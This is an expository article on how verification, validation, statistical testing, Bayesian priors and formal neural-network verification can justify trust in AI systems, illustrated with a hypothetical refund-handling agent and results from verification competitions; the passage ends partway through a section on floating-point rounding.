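# Verification and validation evidence for trusting AI-driven systems

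## What verification and validation are meant to establish

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a system is fit to rely on. *Verification* checks that the system meets its stated specification. *Validation* checks that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended purpose in real use. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarised verification as the question "[Are we] building the product right?" and validation as "[Are we] building the right product?", as quoted in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026). Both practices are older than modern AI and now have to cover systems whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

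Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle its refund requests. An *agent* is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's refund policy, and then pays or declines. It handles 10,000 requests a week. A failure is a refund that the policy forbids, and the shop will tolerate one failure per 1,000 requests, or about ten a week. The policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. Verification checks whether the agent follows that rule, while validation also checks whether the policy treats customers well. If the policy doesn't cover goods that arrive broken, the agent could follow it perfectly and still treat customers badly.

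Boehm's questions are a simplification. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) notes that some engineers find them insufficient and separate validation of the requirements from validation of the finished system. In safety-critical industries, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), engineers look for hazards and write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. Validation means showing that those requirements would keep people safe. Verification then compares the specification with the requirements and the finished system with the specification. It also includes checking that any parts nobody asked for, such as unused functions in a software library, do no harm. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation depends on assumptions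 about the surrounding world, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard getting those assumptions right as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a problem's cause from its effects. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

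Suppose a developer at the shop leaves last year's policy, with a 60-day limit, among the documents the agent consults. The outdated document is a fault, and it lies dormant until a customer writes on day 45. The agent then marks the order as eligible, which is an error. If the money goes out, the shop has a failure. A separate check in the payment system could still prevent the failure by stopping the payment, even though the fault and the error had both occurred.

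According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. An agent can therefore meet every written requirement and still fail, and verification alone would never reveal the failure.

The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

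### The three parts of a reliability claim

Nobody can check the bare statement that an agent is reliable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure should cover both the result and how the system reaches it. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures. They treat it as a success when a system detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person. The shop's definition, however, covers only forbidden refunds, so an agent that declined every request would have a perfect record. To protect customers, the shop would need a second definition that covers wrongful refusals and has its own tolerable rate.

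A person or program, called a *test oracle*, must then apply the definition to decide whether each test result is right or wrong. For example, a clerk might compare each of the agent's decisions with the written policy. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines an automated oracle that compares the final contents of a database with what the correct actions would have produced. The oracle also searches the agent's reply for certain strings, so this check depends on the reply's language. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that an oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect. Even a careful oracle can mislead when failures are rare. A clerk who misjudges one in 200 sound decisions would wrongly report about 50 failures a week, five times the number the shop tolerates.

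The *operating envelope* is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. For vehicles, engineers call this the operational design domain. The refund agent's envelope might include customers who write in English, orders from the shop's own site, the current policy, and specific versions of the model and the payment tool. Pan and colleagues would add expected changes in context and adversarial conditions, which for a shop means customers who try to trick the agent.

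Inside the envelope some inputs are common and others rare. The *operational profile* records how often each kind of input occurs in real use: 60% of requests might concern clothes that do not fit, and 1% might concern gifts. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits the notion to a 1993 work by Musa, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the profile of an agent workflow from a log of past use. The profile turns knowledge about separate kinds of request into an overall failure rate:

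p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of requests that are of kind x, F(x) is the probability that the agent fails on such a request, and the sum runs over all kinds. Suppose the agent's only mistake is applying the outdated 60-day policy. If one request in 50 arrives between day 31 and day 60, and the agent approves them all, then p is 0.02 and the shop pays 200 forbidden refunds a week, far over its limit. Another shop with the same software and the same fault, but with only one request in 5,000 in that window, pays two a week, well under the limit.

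By the same reasoning, a benchmark score is not a reliability claim. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks of the easier kind for every harder one would see about 87% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%. Testers looking for faults deliberately choose hard and suspicious cases, but to estimate a failure rate, they have to sample cases as they occur in use or reweight the results to match.

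### What evidence can and cannot reduce

Evidence can reduce *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not *aleatory uncertainty*, which comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin: no amount of data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence. Whether the shop's agent mishandles orders paid for with gift cards is an epistemic question, which some test orders could answer. Which customers will write next Tuesday is a matter of chance. Zhao explains that both uncertainties remain even for a conventional program that always behaves the same way, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive.

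The source of the evidence also matters. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions of data, one where every label is a coin flip and another where a single hidden bit fixes the label. No amount of data from the coin-flip region reveals anything about the hidden bit, but one observation from the other region reveals it. Similarly, a year of domestic orders may teach the shop's manager nothing about orders from abroad, while a short batch of foreign test orders would help at once.

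Some researchers doubt that the division suits agents. *Position* (2025) argues that it is too simple for systems that hold long conversations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds sources of uncertainty that fit neither category cleanly, but still uses the distinction because the two kinds call for different actions. An agent should ask the customer to clarify an ambiguous request, but if it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or hand the case over. The division remains useful for judging evidence because it separates what further testing could settle from what the shop must handle some other way, such as by capping the size of refunds.

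### Trust and justified trust

*Justified trust* is relying on a system only as far as the evidence supports. A manager who trusts the refund agent because it writes politely and nobody has complained yet does not have justified trust. The idea is old in engineering. Avižienis and colleagues give the original definition of dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes justified trust as "well-founded and demonstrable", so other people should also be able to see the grounds for it. Engineers often present those grounds as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence.

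*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. If the manager's confidence would stay the same after the agent's failure rate doubled, that confidence doesn't depend on the agent's reliability, even if the agent has performed well so far. Experiments follow the same logic, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), with researchers typically altering how trustworthy a tool is and then measuring how much people rely on it. A manager who trusts the agent too much lets it pay out sums that nobody should leave to it, while too little trust means that a clerk redoes every decision and the agent saves no work.

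### Why learned systems strain the older practice

In the most demanding industries, justified trust rests on understanding as much as on testing. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure for a commercial aircraft at about one in a billion flight hours, which testing alone could not feasibly demonstrate. Engineers therefore examine the design and construction until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. This is much harder with machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, using a large but limited set of training examples, and the model's inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that builders should surround the model with simpler guards that engineers understand. They contrast this with efforts to assure the model itself through careful training and examination, and see merit in both.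 On their rough scale, a target of one failure in 1,000 requires only "weak" assurance, so the refund agent is a comparatively easy case.

Verification also needs a specification, and people often cannot write one for what they want from a language model. A refund policy is unusually explicit, but the shop may also want the agent to be considerate towards an upset customer, and no document states when a reply is considerate enough. *Specifications* (2024) argues that developers must reduce such ambiguity before they can apply engineering principles to these systems. Oracles have the same problem. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes, an agent may give several equally acceptable responses to one query, so a check has to accept legitimate variation and still catch failures.

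The same test can give different results when it is repeated. A language model normally draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable option, yet its output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches whose size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different sums. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models with identical prompts at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

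Those percentages are not failure rates, because a differently worded reply may contain the same decision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency of outcome directly. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If it scores 0, passing a single test would not help predict the result of the next attempt.

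Evidence can also go out of date. Zhao counts the model, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the routing of requests as part of what an assessor has tested, and cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Pan and colleagues ask teams to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. Circumstances can also change while the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it to a technician as current. The technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

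A shop that wants to know whether its agent stays within one failure per 1,000 requests can draw on many kinds of evidence. It can run tests and count the failures, and for some neural networks it can ask for a mathematical proof. Controlled tests of the whole agent on complete tasks may help operators predict where it will fail. Quality gates can block a poor version before release, and runtime monitors check the released version. Other evidence comes from field records, incident reports, and surveys and experiments on what people rely on. An assurance case has to combine all of this evidence into one argument.

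## How much can be learned from tests that find no failures

A long run of tests without a failure is the simplest evidence for a reliability claim. Suppose the refund agent fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop tolerates one failure per 1,000 requests. An agent that fails exactly that often would pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that an agent meets the limit. The same agent would pass 2,995 tests in a row only 5% of the time.

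After 2,995 tests with no failures, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below one in 1,000. The required number of tests, n, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the highest tolerable failure rate. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is very close to 3/p when p is small, so reducing the tolerable rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many tests. The 95% confidence means that a rule of accepting only agents that pass all the tests would accept an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the tests.

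The rule rejects many good agents. An agent that fails half as often as the shop tolerates has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To reject fewer of them, the shop could allow one failure. The chance of accepting an agent at the limit is then the probability of no failures plus the probability of exactly one, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 4,740 tests. The shop should choose its plan in advance, because if it starts with 2,995 tests and extends the run to 4,740 only when exactly one fails, an agent at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of acceptance.

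Allowing a failure during testing makes sense only if the agent is left unchanged. Once a developer repairs the fault, the earlier tests were run on a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures.

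This much testing is practical for the refund agent, since 2,995 requests are about two days of traffic. But the shop may also fear a failure that would empty its bank account. If it will tolerate that failure in at most one in ten million requests, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure, or more than 57 years of traffic.

### Aviation's billion hours

Aircraft makers face a stricter version of the same problem, because their target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the testing needed would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies of the system running at once, it would still take over a century. Completing this test without a failure would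 give only even odds that the system will survive another billion hours. The 3/p rule, which uses 95% confidence, would require three times as much testing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same impasse and looked for ways around it, including testing faster than real time. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could complete the required testing in 16 days. The refund agent can also be tested faster than real time, because a computer can feed it stored requests without waiting for customers. A flight-control computer, however, takes in ten or more inputs every second, so testers can do little to speed up its testing.

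Another approach is to find faults, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied it to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw these diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures.

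A third possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But confirming that independence requires waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. The experiments that Butler and Finelli review give little support for independence. In the best known, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is likely to trip up another team's program too.

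According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation authorities do not require developers to show statistically that design faults are rare enough, and instead accept proof that they followed high-quality practices. Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing as well as evidence of good production, but usually for systems that are one of several layers of protection and so have less extreme targets.

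### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the American research organisation RAND, makes the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

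This shows only that the rate is below the human one, and only if nobody dies. Measuring the rate takes many more miles. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion.

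The benchmark can also change during a long test. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start might not match them at the end. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. However, commercial fleets such as Waymo's can build up very long records afterwards.

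Deaths are hard to test for because they are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car causes injuries no more often than human drivers do. For reported crashes of all kinds, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about minor crashes from a feasible amount of driving, but has to support claims about deaths in some other way.

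### What earlier knowledge adds

These calculations ignore how the system was designed and built. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, and that an assessor should ask how much confidence the test driving adds to what those precautions already justify. The assessor can do this with Bayesian statistics by stating a *prior*, the degree of confidence held before the tests, and updating it with the results.

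Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens with no prior knowledge at all. Treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the outset. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), so after a clean run the high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of surviving m more hours:

n / (n + m)

After n clean hours, the odds of surviving another n are therefore even. The chance of surviving another 10n is only one in 11.

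An assessor who has studied the design can do better, but turning that study into a probability for every possible failure rate is very hard. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that experts judge probabilities well only where they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Hardly anyone gets such feedback about extremely reliable software. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor, such as the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

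Suppose that a faulty system would fail in any given hour with probability q. The chance of a clean run of n hours is then P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ, because a fault-free system always survives and a faulty one survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of surviving n hours and then m more has the same form, with n + m in place of n. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next m hours once the first n have gone well:

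R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor does not know q, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a system that failed often would have failed during the tests, and one that almost never failed would probably survive the next period too. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no mixture of failure rates gives a lower R than the worst single rate.

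For a prior of 95% and a future period ten times as long as the tests, write x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system passes the tests. The formula becomes:

R = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

R reaches its minimum of 0.964 when x is about 0.78. In this worst case, a faulty system has a 78% chance of passing the tests and only a 9% chance of lasting through the period that follows. This result is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely.

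The same formula gives the minimum chance of survival for other periods and priors:

| Further operation after n clean hours | No prior knowledge | 50% prior | 95% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |
| n | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 100n | 1% | 52% | 95.3% |

Most of the 96.4% comes from the prior. A system that is 95% likely to be fault-free has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even if nobody tests it. The failure-free run adds 1.4 percentage points over the tenfold period and almost nothing over a longer one.

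The tests matter more for the case where the prior is wrong. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic faults, but would bring down one flight in 100 if it did have them. Few people would accept that risk. A thousand clean flights would practically rule out a rate that high, since software that bad would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of completing them.

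Prior knowledge helps less when the claim is about the failure rate itself. Bishop and colleagues suppose that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target. Even this strong belief only reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

### Bootstrapping

A new aircraft type builds up its billion flight hours gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that in the first year, with few aircraft in service, the operator might need assurance for only 100,000 hours. With a strong prior, 10,000 hours of testing would support that. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support assurance for ten times as many hours, and so on as the fleet grows. Engineers call this *bootstrapping*.

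Bishop and colleagues turn the idea into a planning rule. They define a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation over which the risk of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. With a 95% prior and a limit of 2%, the horizon is about twice the mishap-free operation so far. A fleet of constant size that has completed one year without a mishap could therefore plan two more years of operation. If the fleet doubles after the first year, the same horizon covers only one more year. An operator can thus control the risk by deciding how fast the fleet grows.

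Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman, a researcher in vehicle safety, considers bootstrapping unsound if it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when the prior confidence is justified. The table supports this view, since without prior knowledge, an operator who moved to a period ten times longer would have a 91% chance of seeing a failure.

Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. With a 95% prior, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in the first 100,000 hours is 3.6%. Spread evenly, that is about one failure in 2.8 million hours, a rate hundreds of times the aviation target. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the practice is still ethical if the early risk is always low enough to be tolerable and the operator uses experience to reduce it further. This follows the British principle that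 even a tolerable risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The formula does not determine whether a 3.6% chance of a crash is tolerable, and a regulator who thought it too high would have to demand a stronger prior.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these results assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the refund agent still applies last year's 60-day limit, and the shop tests it with another shop's records, in which only one request in 5,000 falls between day 31 and day 60. There is a 55% chance that 2,995 tests drawn from those records include no such request, in which case the agent passes. If one in 50 of the shop's own requests falls in that period, the agent will then fail 20 times as often as the shop tolerates. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that using a system "randomly" does not solve this. Testers need an accurate operational profile and need to sample from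 it correctly.

A poor oracle also distorts the count of failures. If the clerk who checks the results overlooks half of the forbidden refunds, 2,995 clean tests show only that the failure rate is below two in 1,000, and the shop would need twice as many clean tests to support its original claim. False alarms do less damage because someone can recheck each one, whereas nobody rechecks the failures that the clerk missed.

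Independence is easy to lose when test cases are scarce. A developer might write 300 refund requests and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the agent's decision depends on the facts of the case, not the wording, the ten versions pass or fail together. The shop then has only 300 independent tests, which support an upper limit of about one failure in 100. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that successive miles on a road are not independent either, but consider it tolerable to assume independence when mishaps are rare.

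The system and its surroundings must also stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby mention changes from software updates, new security threats and data that build up inside a system over time. An update to the model can invalidate the shop's 2,995 tests, and customers who discover a trick that works will use it more often than it appeared in the test sample.

Evidence gathered before a change may still be useful afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to somewhat easier conditions, with the share of adverse driving scenarios falling from 14% to 9%. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the safety claim. Confidence rises to 84% after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, or to 90% if 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions are also counted. Further evidence from the old conditions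 adds little because the assessor still doubts whether it applies to the new ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar methods for new versions of a vehicle's software. These methods depend on an argument that the change was an improvement.

### Why a neural network rarely earns the prior

The assessor has to justify the 95% before the clean run begins. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two possible grounds. Either the same process has already produced similar products without faults, or experience shows that the checks on this product catch nearly all faults. Neither is easy to establish, even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach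 95%, a developer would need to have produced 18 similar fault-free products in a row. Nobody could be certain that the earlier products had no faults, and engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Costly assessments can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both of which were checked thoroughly before operation.

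Bishop and colleagues observe that an assessor of a neural network also lacks the mature methods for checking conventional code against its requirements. A prior that puts 95% probability on zero faults is hard to believe in any case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that failures of self-driving software have already killed people, which suggests assuming some failure rate above zero and aiming for "safe enough". Strigini and Povyakalo's method allows the assessor to do this by placing most of the belief on a very low failure rate instead of on zero, but the assessor must then justify that rate.

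Some researchers try to build the prior from tests of the network itself. Neural networks can misjudge an input almost identical to one they handle correctly, so passing a test on one input is weak evidence that the network will handle similar inputs correctly. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues estimated how often a network that sorts inputs into categories makes mistakes in small regions around many inputs, then weighted the results by the operational profile. They described profile-based testing of machine learning as still at an early stage and knew of only two earlier studies that had tried it.

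*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that evidence gathered before road testing would have to support very strong beliefs to make much difference. According to the paper, part of that evidence is likely to come from guards that don't use machine learning, like those that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

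## What mathematical proof can guarantee about a neural network

Testing checks inputs one at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A program called a *verifier* takes a trained network f, a region D of possible inputs and a property P that the output should have, and tries to prove that f(x) has property P for every x in D. A successful proof covers rare inputs in D as well as common ones, so it needs no operational profile, but it does not cover inputs outside D.

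Many of these proofs concern *robustness*. For a photograph that a network labels correctly, D might contain every image that can be produced by slightly changing the brightness of its pixels, and the property is that the label stays the same. Other properties are closer to engineering requirements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges.

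### A bound worked by hand

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

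The task is to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between the two inputs, which is at most 1.

The method that needs the least computation carries a range of possible values through each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the upper bound of 2 is above 1.5. The bound is too high because the method calculates the ranges of h₁ and h₂ separately, even though they can't both be 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

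Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

In this procedure, called *branch-and-bound*, the verifier calculates a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, but the verifier could have refuted it with a *counterexample*, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

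Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel out. The best verifiers combine linear bounds like this one with branch-and-bound.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The simple ranges in the example never support a false claim, but they failed to confirm a true one, so they are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound can make the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to find. A program that only searches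 for counterexamples, and reports "true" when it finds none, is complete but unsound.

Complete verification can take a very long time. Each neuron that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. A good bound can sometimes settle a huge group of cases at once. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

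The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic puzzles, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into small neural networks. A network's output reaches a certain level only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

### What current verifiers can settle

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or *instance*, combines a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and that the organisers used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted the property in 2,575 instances from the regular benchmarks.

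*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the July 2026 edition, which had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%), followed by Vibecheck with 92% and PyRAT with 79%. Almost a third of the regular instances involve tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. It settled 91% of the remaining instances.

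Its results varied widely between benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
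| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-advice networks show how much verifiers have improved. Early attempts on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties are easier to check because they allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases, and transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than simpler networks, which makes them harder to bound. The language model behind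 the refund agent is also a transformer, and with billions of parameters it is far larger than any network in the competition.

Memory also limits what can be verified. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues reduce the memory needed by breaking the problem into smaller ones. The proof for each part of a network relies on an assumption about that part's input, which the proof for the preceding part must guarantee. On 7 networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers.

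Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that correctly labels 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs. α,β-CROWN can prove for 66.0% of the photographs that the label stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy is 57.2% and the proven share is 35.5%.

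Each proof covers only one photograph and the images very close to it. A developer who expects a similar share of future photographs to pass must assume that those photographs resemble the test set. Any claim about the network's performance in use therefore depends on the operational profile, which was not needed for the individual proofs.

### Checking the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, either for a wrong verdict or for a refutation without a valid counterexample. Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. The winner received one penalty, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received none.

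Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Mistaken proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, and a proof stands unless a competing tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT got full marks because no other tool refuted any of them, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its result could be a real advance or an undetected error. Some benchmarks include hidden counterexamples or puzzles with known answers to help catch such errors.

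A verifier can also produce a proof that a separate program can check. These proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps. The best version of this method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

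Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Its users would then need to trust only the proof checker, not thousands of lines of AI-written code.

### From the ideal network to the deployed one

Most proofs concern an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for it. For example, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ should give 1. In single precision, a common number format, it gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴.

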